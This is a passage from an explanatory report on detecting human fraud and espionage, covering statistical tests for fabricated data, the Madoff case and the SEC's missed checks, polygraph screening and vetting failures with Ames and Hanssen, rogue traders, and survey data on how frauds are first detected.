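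Carlisle's analysis also drew attention to PREDIMED, a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. Its researchers checked their records and found that they had not assigned everyone to a diet at random. For example, some people had received the same diet as another member of their household. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the article in 2018 and published a corrected version. Carlisle had correctly flagged a problem, but the cause was a mistake in running the trial.

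Journals can run such tests before publication. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2021) describes checks on the trials that one journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. An editor can also ask for the spreadsheet of individual patient data, which may contain evidence that a table of averages hides, such as a block of rows copied from one group to the other.

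### Missing losses and smooth returns

Hedge funds report a return every month, often based on the manager's own estimate of what the fund's assets are worth. Nicolas Bollen and Veronika Pool (2009) pooled the monthly returns of many funds and found that small gains far outnumbered small losses, though one would expect a loss of 0.1% to be almost as common as a gain of 0.1%. Some managers who had lost a little had apparently raised their valuations enough to report a gain.

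The gap was absent in the months just before an audit and in funds whose assets were easy to value. This is evidence against one explanation Bollen and Pool considered, skill at avoiding losses, because one would expect skill to work just as well in those cases.

A shortage of small losses across many funds is good evidence that some managers misreport, but the same shortage in a single fund is weak evidence against its manager. An honest fund with an average return of 1% a month and a standard deviation of 3% should have about two months in five years with a loss of less than 0.25%, but it has roughly a 15% chance of having none.

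Managers can also smooth their returns. If a fund gains 6% in May and loses 4% in June, the manager might report the two-month average, a gain of 1%, for June. Doing this every month leaves the long-run average unchanged but cuts the standard deviation by 29%, which raises the Sharpe ratio by about 41%.

Smoothing raises the serial correlation of a fund's returns, which is the correlation between each month's return and the previous month's. If the true returns are unrelated from month to month, averaging each one with the previous month's raises the serial correlation from 0 to 0.5. But honest funds that hold private loans or buildings can also have high serial correlation, because these assets rarely trade and their valuations are slow to reflect news.

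### Bernard Madoff's steady returns

Madoff ran a well-known share-dealing firm in New York and, more secretly, managed money for clients. The money management was a Ponzi scheme, a form of fabricated performance in which the operator pays earlier investors with money from later ones.

Madoff said he used a "split-strike conversion", which meant buying shares in large American companies from the S&P 100 index, buying puts on the index to limit losses, and selling calls to help pay for the puts. Selling a call gives up gains above a fixed price, because the buyer gets the right to purchase at that price. The options narrow the range of possible returns, but within that range the portfolio still rises and falls with share prices. The S&P 500 fell in 36 of the 96 months that Lo's simulation covered, and a genuine version of the strategy should have lost a little in most of those 36.

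*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009) describes the warnings that reached the SEC, where Kotz was inspector general. In 1992 the SEC learned of an investment company that placed all its clients' money with Madoff, promised "100%" safe investments, and claimed consistent returns for many years without a loss. In May 2003 a hedge fund manager complained that Madoff's strategy had shown no correlation with the stock market in over ten years, and that nobody else could reproduce his returns.

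Steady returns alone could not prove fraud, since Madoff might have been unusually skilled or had some secret advantage. The options he claimed to trade were stronger evidence. One contract on the S&P 100 covers 100 units of the index. With the index at 570, for illustration, protecting $10 billion of shares would take about 175,000 put contracts. In 2004 SEC examiners found e-mails in which employees of another firm had examined this problem because of their own investment with Madoff. The employees concluded that too few options traded on the exchange for him to be trading there. They also thought it inconceivable that he could find anyone to take the other side of such large trades privately.

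Like the GRIM test, this reasoning shows that the reported activity could not have happened. Société Générale's inspectors used a similar calculation to show that Jérôme Kerviel could not have earned €25 million from his official business. But showing that Madoff's reported strategy was impossible didn't establish what he was really doing. In *Resubmitted Madoff SEC Meeting.doc* (2005), Harry Markopolos, the analyst who warned the SEC most persistently, called a Ponzi scheme likely but saw a "slight chance" that the returns were real and came from front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders).

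Markopolos worked for Rampart Investment Management in Boston, which asked him in 1999 to figure out how Madoff's strategy worked. He says in *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* that four hours of research in February 2000 proved mathematically that Madoff was a fraud. That May he sent eight pages to the SEC's Boston office. He sent a longer version in 2001, in October by his own account and in March by Kotz's. His 2005 version, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", was 19 pages long and gave 29 reasons for doubt, according to Institutional Investor's *The Number 29*.

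### Why the SEC did not verify the trades

Between 1992 and 2008 the SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff and knew of two sceptical magazine articles. It carried out two investigations and three examinations related to his investment business. According to Kotz, the SEC never verified Madoff's trading with an independent third party, though staff came close several times. The inspector general's experts considered such verification the most critical step in investigating a possible Ponzi scheme.

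| When | Outside source | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds records of who owns American shares | Staff obtained DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| December 2003 | NASD, the securities industry's own regulator | Examiners drafted a request for trading data but never sent it |
| May 2005 | Barclays, which Madoff said cleared his European trades | The bank reported no recent transactions in his account, and nobody followed up |
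| Investigation from 2006 | NASD | It reported that Madoff had no options positions on the date in question, and staff took no further steps |
| Investigation from 2006 | The supposed other parties to his trades in Europe | Staff drafted a letter but decided not to send it |

Kotz believes that a request to DTC itself in 1992 would very probably have exposed the fraud that year, 16 years before it collapsed.

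In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number and expected them to call on Monday morning, but nobody checked. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general's office, according to ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

These failures had several causes. The examiners were relatively inexperienced and concentrated on front-running, and the ones who drafted the NASD letter said the data would take too long to review. When examiners caught Madoff in a contradiction, they either disregarded it or asked him about it and accepted his answer. He told one team he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options in January 2004, which contradicted others' reports about his strategy. Two offices examined him at the same time, unaware of each other until Madoff told one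 of them.

The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* found no evidence that staff who worked on the cases had improper connections to Madoff. His reputation may have mattered more. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010), Senator Richard Shelby said the inspector general's report showed that SEC staff had given Madoff more deference than they gave the people who reported him.

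SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) compares Madoff's paperwork with outside records, which the examiners had not done. His paperwork for one client, Fairfield Sentry, implied that the fund held 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies on 26 January 2005, but DTC's records showed only 90,200 for his entire firm. The trading figures didn't match either. For example, Madoff's statements for two other funds showed trades in 1,643,600 Oracle shares on 14 March 2005, but his firm had reported only about 136,850 to the NASD's trade-reporting system.

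Madoff could have replied that he held and traded the remaining shares in Europe. The experts thought this unlikely because few people traded these companies' shares there before the American market opened. But they accepted that examiners would have needed to ask European institutions to be sure. Madoff's clients could not have made the comparison, because only regulators and a few market bodies had access to the records.

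Many private firms had decided not to invest because of the same warning signs. Others took comfort from the SEC's examinations, which Madoff mentioned to hesitant investors, so the examinations that missed the fraud also helped it grow.

The fraud ended in December 2008, when Madoff confessed after clients asked for more money than he had during the financial crisis. He pleaded guilty in March 2009, and a judge sentenced him to 150 years in prison. ABA Journal puts the scheme at $65 billion, including profits Madoff had invented.

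### What a flag justifies

Most statistical flags are weaker than the evidence against Madoff. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 funds, of which 10 are fraudulent. The test catches 70% of the fraudulent funds and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It therefore flags 7 frauds and 99 honest funds, and misses 3 frauds. A flagged fund has a 6.6% chance of being fraudulent, up from 1% before the test.

If the regulator closed all 106 flagged funds, 93% of the closures would be mistakes. But it could ask an independent depository whether each fund's assets exist. That takes some staff time and does little harm to an honest manager, so a 6.6% chance of fraud is more than enough to justify it. If the depository's records match the fund's, the regulator can drop the matter.

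A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it is just as accurate, about 5 frauds and 10 honest funds would fail both tests, so one in three of the funds flagged by both would be fraudulent. This calculation doesn't hold if the tests' mistakes are related. For example, an honest fund that holds private loans might be flagged for both smooth returns and too few small losses because its assets are hard to value.

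Running many tests and counting any single failure raises the risk of flagging someone honest. If each of 20 independent tests wrongly flags 5% of honest funds, about 64% of honest funds will fail at least one. An investigator who tries test after test on someone they already suspect will therefore probably find a failure, even if that person is honest. It is fairer to choose the tests beforehand and apply them to everyone.

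GRIM is different because an impossible average is certainly an error if the test's conditions hold. The cause of the error is still uncertain, and base rates still matter in judging it, since typing mistakes are much more common than fabrication. The right response is to ask for the original answers and recalculate the average.

### Forgers who know the tests

People can also learn to pass these tests. A researcher who invents 28 answers and averages them will never fail GRIM, and raising 10 to randomly chosen powers produces numbers that obey Benford's law. Jan Hendrik Schön could have added fresh random noise to each curve instead of printing the same curve twice. Publishing a test therefore makes it less useful against careful forgers, though it will still catch people who have never heard of it and frauds committed before it was published.

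Sometimes a forger can pass a statistical test only by giving up the benefit of the fraud. Madoff could easily have invented a few bad months, but his steady returns were part of what attracted clients. A scientist fabricating data could likewise report a weaker, messier effect, but might then be unable to publish it in a leading journal.

Even a perfect test for fabricated numbers would miss people whose results are real, such as a fund manager who hides the risk of a crash or a spy like Ana Montes, who did her official job well.

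## Polygraphs and security vetting of trusted insiders

To catch a spy like Ana Montes, an agency has to examine the person as well as the work. American agencies vet people by looking into their past and finances before granting a security clearance and at intervals afterwards. Some also use a polygraph.

### What a polygraph records

A polygraph, or lie detector, records bodily responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner infers from changes in these responses whether the person is lying. Both lying and the fear of being disbelieved can make someone's heart beat faster. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists, concludes that almost a century of research gives little reason to expect very high accuracy. It also cites evidence that truthful people may react like liars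 if others already believe they are guilty.

A polygraph works best when the question concerns a known event and has a clear answer, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?" Investigators had a question of this kind for Clayton Lonetree, a Marine who had guarded the American embassy in Moscow. They asked whether he had let the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, into the building. He said he hadn't, and polygraph tests supported him, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence.

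In a screening test, the examiner doesn't know of any particular offence, so has to ask general questions, such as whether the person has ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorised. Suppose two employees have each mentioned a secret project to a colleague in the corridor. If one feels guilty when answering no and the other has forgotten the conversation, their charts will differ even though they did the same thing. The examiner seldom finds out who was telling the truth, so it is hard to measure how often the test is wrong.

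Screening applicants is harder still, because the agency wants to know what they will do in the future. In August 1984 the CIA gave a polygraph test to Rosario Casas, who was about to marry its officer Aldrich Ames, and found no sign of deception. The result was probably correct, since Ames had not yet started spying. Ten years later she pleaded guilty to charges arising from his espionage.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

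In March 1999 the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began planning polygraph screening for about 800 employees. Congress expanded the programme to 13,000 people that October and to about 20,000 the next year, according to Cumming's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2003). The National Research Council's committee examined whether science supported screening on this scale.

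The committee based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies, all of specific incidents, typically mock crimes. Only four imitated screening by following the incident with general questions. Laboratory volunteers also have much less to lose than real suspects. Studies of real cases are flawed because researchers can count a failed test as correct if it leads to a confession, but may never find out if a liar passes. The committee judged most of the relevant research too weak to meet the usual standard for American government science funding.

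The National Research Council's 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* concluded that polygraph tests about specific incidents can distinguish lies from truth "well above chance, though well below perfection", at least among people not trained to beat the test. Polygraph screening is almost certainly less accurate.

The committee illustrated this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed that a random spy would look more deceptive than a random loyal employee 90% of the time, which is better than it expected of real screening. The examiner can choose how suspicious a chart must look before someone fails. The last two rows of the table follow from the committee's figures.

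| | Sensitive setting | Lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Share of those passing who are spies | 0.02% | 0.08% |

At the sensitive setting, only about one in 200 of the people who fail is a spy. If the Department of Energy had screened 20,000 employees this way, about 3,200 would have failed. The lenient setting classifies 99.5% of employees correctly, which is less accurate than passing everybody, at 99.9%. The committee noted that the Department of Energy, the Defense Department and the FBI reported very few failures, and inferred that their programmes must miss most deceptive employees.

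Doctors also screen healthy people with imperfect tests, but they usually have a more accurate test for anyone who gets a positive result. Polygraph screening has no such follow-up test, so an agency has to investigate each person who fails, which can be slow. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI took an average of 357 days to resolve employee polygraphs that suggested deception or an attempt to beat the test, according to the news site HSToday.

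The committee advised against relying on polygraphs to screen employees. It said that if agencies used them anyway, they should follow a failed test with a detailed investigation and never penalize an employee based on the test alone.

### Deterrence and admissions

Defenders of screening say it can work even if it detects few lies, because the prospect of a test may deter people from spying and the interview may lead others to admit things they have hidden.

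Ames's case offers some evidence that polygraphs deter spying. He later said that he might not have decided to spy in April 1985 if he had known he would face a polygraph the next year. His previous test had been in 1976, so he could easily have thought the risk was small. But when the CIA scheduled the test, he took it and went on spying for almost eight years. His remark was also easy for him to make, and it shifts some of the blame for his decision to the CIA.

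The evidence that polygraph examinations elicit admissions is stronger. The CIA hired Edward Lee Howard in 1981 and told him about several of its Soviet sources to prepare him for a post in Moscow. During a polygraph examination in 1983, he made admissions serious enough for the CIA to dismiss him. The test probably kept an unsuitable officer out of Moscow, but Howard already knew about the sources and was bitter about losing his job. The Senate committee says he is believed to have met the KGB in January 1985 and presumably betrayed several operations. He would have been much less dangerous if the CIA had tested him before telling him about the sources.

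The National Research Council found many anecdotes about such admissions but no direct scientific evidence of how useful they are. It also found no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inert machine they believe is one. The defenders could still be right, because even an inaccurate machine can deter people who fear it. But that deterrence depends on employees trusting the test more than the evidence justifies. Security officials may also trust it too much, and the committee worried that they would relax other precautions once someone had passed.

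### The two tests that Ames passed

On 2 May 1986, Ames took his first polygraph since he began spying. He reacted when the examiner asked whether a foreign intelligence service had tried to recruit him, and said his work on Soviet operations made him sensitive to the subject. The examiner repeated the questions, decided he was truthful and described him as "bright [and] direct".

The FBI reviewed the charts in June 1993 and concluded that nobody had resolved that reaction. It also saw significant signs of deception in Ames's responses to questions about disclosing classified material. But by then the FBI already suspected him, and deception is easier to find in a chart when one expects it.

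By late 1990 CIA investigators had reason to question his finances, because he earned less than $70,000 a year and had bought a $540,000 house with no recorded mortgage. They waited for his next routine polygraph, in April 1991, because an early test might have alerted him. This time he reacted when the examiner asked whether he was hiding contacts with foreigners. After several hours, the examiner stopped and asked him to come back. Four days later a different examiner tested him and he passed.

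The CIA had finished a new background investigation of Ames on the day of the first session but didn't give the examiner the results. To keep the test looking routine, the examiners asked only the standard questions about money. The first examiner noted afterwards that he didn't think Ames was a spy but was "not 100% convinced because of the money situation".

Several current and former polygraph examiners blamed the way their colleagues had run both sessions and called the charts invalid. They may be right, but an agency that uses polygraphs has to rely on the examiner as well as the machine. The criticism also would not have helped the CIA at the time, because nobody had called the charts invalid when Ames passed.

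### Background checks and finances

A background reinvestigation repeats parts of the original check, typically interviews with colleagues and neighbours and a search for debts or arrests. In the CIA's reinvestigation of Ames, completed in April 1991, colleagues said he left his safe open and lived beyond his salary. One said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back because Ames didn't fit the profile. The security officer who assessed the results saw no implications for counter-intelligence.

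Ames had told colleagues that his wife came from a rich Colombian family. An officer the CIA sent to Bogotá in July 1991 reported, based on very limited information, that the family was prominent and financially stable. Ames's story was also plausible because a similar one had recently proved true. In 1988 the CIA began investigating another employee, who had trouble passing polygraphs and spent far more than their salary. After a year, the employee showed that the money came from a spouse's inheritance, but still lost access to sensitive work. The case had taken up much of the time of the only investigator assigned to the CIA's lost Soviet operations.

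That employee had to show where the money came from, but nobody asked Ames to. He had prepared for the question with a notarised letter describing the house as a gift from his mother-in-law. In August 1991 a joint CIA-FBI team put him on a list of 29 employees for priority attention, but it didn't ask for his financial records until ten months later, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Bank and credit card records received that summer showed spending and deposits far beyond his salary.

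The FBI lacked many of these checks. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting, and Investigating* (2003) calls Robert Hanssen a mediocre agent and says the FBI never gave him a polygraph in 25 years. After Ames's arrest in 1994, managers in the FBI's national security division asked for random polygraph tests, but senior management refused, largely out of a reasonable concern about false positives. At the lenient setting in the committee's example, one test would have had only a 20% chance of catching Hanssen.

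The FBI reinvestigated Hanssen's background just once, in 1996, two decades after hiring him. The main investigators did not interview him and had no access to his personnel file, security file or credit reports. They mostly spoke to people he had named as references. Even so, they found several warning signs, which the FBI did not resolve.

Hanssen said that a requirement to disclose his finances in detail would have deterred him more than any other security measure. The FBI never asked him for these details, and the Los Angeles Times' *Report Details FBI’s Security Failings and Missed Spy Signals* reports that a commission found the bureau had violated a presidential order requiring such disclosures. He felt safe enough to put thousands of dollars from the KGB into a savings account in his own name at a bank a block from FBI headquarters. But he invented stories about family wealth and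 successful investments, and could have repeated them on a disclosure form. The form would have been most useful if someone had compared it with his bank's records.

Such a comparison would probably have cleared Montes, who had no suspicious income. The Defense Intelligence Agency reinvestigated her in 1991, six years after she joined, and she kept her access for another ten years. After her case, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General recommended that the department's agencies keep charts from counter-intelligence polygraphs for at least 35 years. An agency could then re-examine the charts when new suspicions arise, as the FBI did with Ames's.

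### Continuous vetting

Someone who starts spying soon after a reinvestigation may not face another for years. Under Trusted Workforce 2.0, a reform that began in 2018, the US government has been replacing periodic reinvestigations with continuous vetting. Automated systems check cleared staff against sources such as criminal and financial records, and officials assess the alerts.

Continuous vetting might have flagged Ames before he became a spy, because his divorce left him with more than $33,000 in credit card and other debts. But he said his situation wasn't truly desperate, and plenty of honest people have such debts. Later alerts about his bank transactions would have been much more telling, but the CIA already had some of that evidence. By early 1990 an investigator had found three large transactions in a Treasury database, and the agency still didn't establish where the money came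 from. An automated alert would have arrived sooner, but somebody would still have had to investigate it.

Automated checks might have drawn attention to Hanssen when he resumed spying in 1999, because he had heavy credit card debts and several loans. They would probably have missed Montes, as would a look at her bank records.

Automated checks of arrest and debt records also miss misconduct that colleagues notice but don't report. Hanssen repeatedly broke rules about classified information, and nobody recorded any of these breaches in his personnel or security file. Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted classified documents on the chat platform Discord, also seemed to repeatedly ignore security procedures, according to ClearanceJobs' *DoD Concludes Jack Teixeira Security Review Offers Follow On Instructions* (2023).

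Hanssen searched the FBI's computer system for his name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to see whether he was under investigation. The system logged these searches, but the FBI rarely reviewed such logs without a specific allegation. The inspector general concluded that an audit would have shown he was worth investigating. The audit would have been a process check on records he didn't control, and it would have required no judgement about his character or finances. Six years after his arrest, the inspector general found that the FBI had still not fully adopted measures to track suspicious behaviour by its employees, according to Fox News' *FBI Still Vulnerable to Moles 6 Years After Robert Hanssen Arrest*.

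### How a clearance lowered suspicion

Passing the 1991 polygraph made investigators less suspicious of Ames. The Senate committee says they regarded the test and the background report together as "a clean bill of health", although the report contained several warnings. That autumn, the CIA paused its inquiry into him.

The committee's hypothetical group of 10,000 employees gives a rough idea of how much a pass should have lowered suspicion of Ames. Suppose investigators had thought there was a 10% chance that he was a spy. At the lenient setting, 80% of spies and 99.6% of loyal employees pass, so a pass should have lowered that chance only to about 8%. At the sensitive setting, a pass should have lowered it to 2.6%. Both figures assume a clear pass on a test more accurate than real screening, but Ames needed a second session to pass.

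Ames told investigators that passing his 1986 polygraph gave him confidence and made him less anxious about the next one.

According to the Senate committee, the CIA's operations directorate generally regarded an officer who had completed training, passed the polygraph and served abroad as a "member of the club", whose fitness for the job was then beyond challenge. A presidential advisory board found that even after Howard's betrayal, officers in the Soviet division could not imagine that a colleague could be a spy. The FBI's security programme likewise relied on trust that employees would stay loyal throughout their careers.

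Most of this trust is justified. After the Teixeira case, a Defense Department review found that the overwhelming majority of its staff with access to classified information were trustworthy. An agency could also hardly function if it suspected everyone. But a clearance is little help in identifying which of several cleared people is a spy. In 1991 the joint team counted 198 CIA employees who had access to the lost Soviet operations. All of them had passed the CIA's vetting, so passing was no reason to suspect Ames less than the other 197.

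## How the misconduct was discovered

Vetting could not separate Aldrich Ames from the other 197 CIA employees with access to the lost operations. Sandy Grimes, a CIA officer working on the case, did so in August 1992 by comparing his bank deposits with the dates in 1985 when he had met a Soviet diplomat for lunch. The CIA knew about the lunches because Ames was supposed to be cultivating the diplomat as a source. Ames had deposited $9,000 the day after a lunch in May, $5,000 three days after one in July, and $8,500 on the day of another.

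Ames could explain his lunches with Soviet officials and his money separately. The lunches were part of his job, and he said the money came from his wife's family. It was much harder to explain why the money kept arriving just after he had seen a Soviet official. The timing still didn't prove that he had sold secrets, and the FBI arrested him only in February 1994, after agents searched his rubbish and found a torn note about a meeting in Bogotá.

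The FBI identified Robert Hanssen as a spy by buying a KGB file. In 2000 it paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for the file, which was on an American spy who had kept his name from the Russians. It included a recorded telephone call and a plastic bag that the spy had used to wrap documents. Agents expected to hear the CIA officer they had suspected for years, but some of them recognised Hanssen's voice, and the bag had his fingerprints on it. Hanssen had searched the FBI's computers for signs of an investigation, but he could not control what evidence the KGB kept.

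### A stand-in at Dixon city hall

Dixon's city clerk, Kathe Swanson, discovered Rita Crundwell's secret account in the autumn of 2011 while filling in for her during a long absence. Swanson asked the bank for all of the city's statements, and one was for an account she had never heard of, with payments that had nothing to do with city business. She took the statement to the mayor, who went to the FBI. Swanson and the mayor kept quiet for about six months while agents traced the money, and Crundwell kept working until her arrest.

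The rogue traders gave their banks fewer such chances. According to Société Générale, a manager two levels above Jérôme Kerviel four times formally raised his reluctance to take holidays, but accepted his explanations, which repeatedly mentioned his father's death. At Allfirst, John Rusnak did go on holiday, but he could keep trading while away, which Promontory Financial Group lists among the bank's failures.

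### A telephone call to the other party

In early December 2001, an Allfirst back-office supervisor noticed two of Rusnak's trade tickets on an employee's desk without confirmations. The employee said they needed none because the two options offset each other and the other parties were in Asia. The supervisor replied that every trade needed a confirmation, and that these options didn't offset each other because they expired on different dates. The supervisor says he told the employee to confirm them and any others like them, but the employee says he was only supposed to look into it. Nobody reached the Asian banks for almost two months.

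Meanwhile, the treasurer, David Cronin, was becoming concerned about the size of Rusnak's trading. He had ordered the amount of the bank's money tied up in currency trading cut to below $150 million. It was below that at the end of the year, but in mid-January it jumped in one day to well over $200 million. Cronin also learned that currency turnover in December had been $25 billion. He says he then ordered Rusnak's positions closed, believing that this would reveal any problems. Rusnak's supervisor estimated that closing them would cost no more than $500,000.

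On 30 January the back-office supervisor heard about the closure and asked whether Rusnak was still trading. The supervisor again found tickets without confirmations. This time a search found 12 unconfirmed trades, and the employee contacted the Asian banks that night. The banks either had no such options on their books or did not trade them at all.

By the morning of 1 February, Rusnak had left 12 written confirmations on the employee's desk. He had made them on his own computer, with counterfeit logos, and stored them in a file labelled "fake docs". The back-office staff thought the confirmations looked bogus and insisted on confirming the trades by telephone, despite his threat to quit. Rusnak did not come to work on Monday 4 February.

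The two banks then examined Rusnak's trades with 71 counterparties. Every trade with 19 of them, all in Asia, was fictitious, while 47 others had no fictitious trades. The remaining five were parties to genuine options that he had hidden with false entries. Rusnak was inventing options in the same group of trades that Allfirst had stopped confirming.

In January 2008 Kerviel named an outside broker as the other party to eight large fictitious trades. This set off an alert in the risk department, so he cancelled the trades on 9 January, as he usually did, and the alert disappeared. But the bank's accountants had received a copy of the trading data the day before, to calculate how much capital the bank needed to hold against its risks. When they ran the calculation on 15 January, it still included the eight trades, and the result was far higher than they had expected.

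Kerviel falsely told the accountants that their own department had approved the way he entered the trades. On 17 January he learned that the figure was so high partly because the bank had no agreement for the broker to put up collateral. He then said the real counterparty was a different firm, which brought the figure down to about €390 million. The next day he produced a forged e-mail from that firm. That evening several managers met, and one of them suggested calling his contact there on Saturday. On that call, the bank learned that the trades were fictitious, and by Sunday it had found his €49 billion bet.

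Cancelling a trade changed the current records but not the accountants' copy. The accountants also had a stronger reason to persist than the risk staff, who could close the matter once the alert was gone. The accountants had to produce a capital figure, which they couldn't do until somebody explained the trades.

### Leeson's last day, and two confessions

By late February 1995 Nick Leeson was close to running out of money, because Barings had already sent Singapore twice its own capital. Before the money ran out, on 23 February, a senior settlements clerk on secondment from London noticed a discrepancy in Leeson's account and questioned him, according to Kong's *Collapse of Barings*. Leeson said he had to visit his wife in hospital, left the office and flew with her to Kuala Lumpur that night. His colleagues first feared that he had stolen money, but the next day they found account 88888.

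It is unclear whether the clerk or the losses ended the fraud. Leeson fled because he knew he could not recover the money, and the bank could hardly have kept paying for long. The clerk may have brought the discovery forward by only a few days. Discovering the fraud a few weeks earlier would have mattered much more. The Reserve Bank of Australia notes that in early February Leeson had won back what he had lost since the start of the year, and that a quarter of the eventual gross losses arose on a single day.

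Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, hid losses for about 12 years, and no check exposed him. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), Daiwa said it first learned of the $1.1 billion in losses from a confession, dated 13 July 1995, that he sent to the bank's president. Iguchi had been selling securities that another bank, Bankers Trust, held for Daiwa. Bankers Trust's monthly statements came to him first, so he threw them away and forged new ones on its stationery. Daiwa could have asked Bankers Trust directly what it held in any month of those 12 years. The Independent reports that one of Iguchi's statements showed $4.6 billion of assets, and that Daiwa discovered the true value when it did ask.

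Daiwa did not tell the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about the losses until 18 September, about two months after the date on Iguchi's confession letter. When Iguchi pleaded guilty in October, he said that at least two senior managers had urged him to keep hiding the losses in the meantime, but the bank denied this (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

Kweku Adoboli confessed under more pressure. In September 2011 an accountant at UBS had been asking him about trades that seemed to offset his bets. On 14 September Adoboli left the office and e-mailed the accountant to admit that the trades were fictitious. If he had refused to explain, the accountant could still have asked the supposed other parties, so the confession probably sped up the discovery by days rather than years. Bernard Madoff confessed only when he could no longer pay his clients.

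### Colleagues who noticed something odd

In the spring of 2002, people inside Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, about repeated data in Jan Hendrik Schön's papers. She and Paul McEuen of Cornell compared his figures and found the same random noise in measurements of supposedly different devices. Noise is the small, accidental variation in a measurement, and its pattern should never be the same in two real experiments. Other laboratories' failures to reproduce Schön's results could be blamed on how delicate the experiments were, but identical noise could not. Soon after this discovery, Bell Labs appointed Malcolm Beasley's committee.

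Three junior researchers at Tilburg University exposed Diederik Stapel. In August 2011, after months of noting their doubts about his data, they went to the head of their department. Stapel at first denied inventing data but soon admitted it. People who worked with him could see how he obtained his data, which a journal's reviewers could not. The three took a considerable risk, since Stapel was a dean and could have damaged their careers if they had been wrong.

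Colleagues also helped to expose Ana Montes, though it took five years. A coworker reported her in 1996, and Scott Carmichael, the Defense Intelligence Agency's investigator, interviewed her but could not confirm the suspicion. In 2000 Carmichael heard that the FBI was looking for an unidentified American official who spied for Cuba. The few known details included a visit to the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. Carmichael remembered Montes, and her travel matched. The FBI began watching her, secretly searched her flat and arrested her in September 2001.

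### How often the person's results gave them away

The table groups these 11 people by what led to their exposure.

| What led to exposure | People |
|---|---|
| Records or information the person did not control | Leeson, Rusnak, Kerviel, Crundwell, Montes, Hanssen, Ames |
| Colleagues who saw how the person worked | Stapel |
| Comparison of published results | Schön |
| Confession | Iguchi, Adoboli |

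Some people could go in a different row. Montes might belong with Stapel, because Carmichael would probably not have thought of her without the coworker's report, and Adoboli confessed only after an accountant questioned him. But none of the 11 was exposed because a manager or reviewer found their work poor. Schön comes closest, since physicists caught him by examining his output, but they were looking for repeated data. His papers had already impressed people who were judging the physics.

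This count is not evidence that appraisals seldom catch dishonest people, because it covers mostly people who kept their employers' trust for a long time despite appraisals of their work. A trader who hides a small loss, reports disappointing profits and faces an audit in his second month is unlikely to become famous enough to be included. In the cases counted, after appraisals had failed, information from a source the person could not edit usually exposed the misconduct.

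### Evidence from larger groups of frauds

The survey behind ACFE's 2026 study includes many cases that newspapers never reported. Its examiners recorded how each fraud was first detected and how long it had lasted by then. The table leaves out some detection methods, such as document examination and accidental discovery.

| How someone first detected the fraud | Share of cases | Median duration |
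|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Reconciliation of accounts | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |

Tips exposed almost three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees provided 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Customers and suppliers have their own records of what they paid or received, so they can notice a fraud, much like the Asian banks that had never heard of Rusnak's options. Employees can see how a colleague works, as Stapel's junior researchers could.

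Management review is the closest of these methods to judging someone by results, but the survey doesn't report what the managers reviewed. Some may have noticed poor sales, and others may have compared invoices with deliveries. The 13% figure therefore probably overstates how often performance appraisal exposes fraud.

The durations don't prove that some methods work faster than others. Surveillance may be common in places such as shops, where theft is easy to see on camera. When the police are the first to tell an organisation about a fraud, its own checks have usually missed it for some time. Reconciliation, which compares two records, is more likely to be fast because an employer can do it every month without waiting for anyone to become suspicious.

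A tip also has to reach someone who will act on it. Of the whistleblowers who did not use a formal reporting channel, 32% went first to their direct supervisor. This would work poorly in a bank like Allfirst, where Rusnak's supervisor defended him. Organisations with a hotline or similar channel had a median loss of $100,000 and found frauds after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Better management in general may explain some of that difference, as it may for the survey's other controls.

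The famous cases lasted unusually long. In the survey, a third of the frauds lasted six months or less, and only 5% lasted more than five years. Crundwell's and Iguchi's frauds both lasted more than five years, and Harriette Walters's false tax refunds went on for about two decades.

Fraud by whole companies comes to light through a similar mix of people. In a 2007 working paper, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 19% of them, industry regulators 16%, the media 14%, auditors 14% and the SEC only 6%. The employees' share is close to that in the fraud examiners' survey, where employees' tips exposed about 24% of all cases (55% of the 43% that began with a tip).

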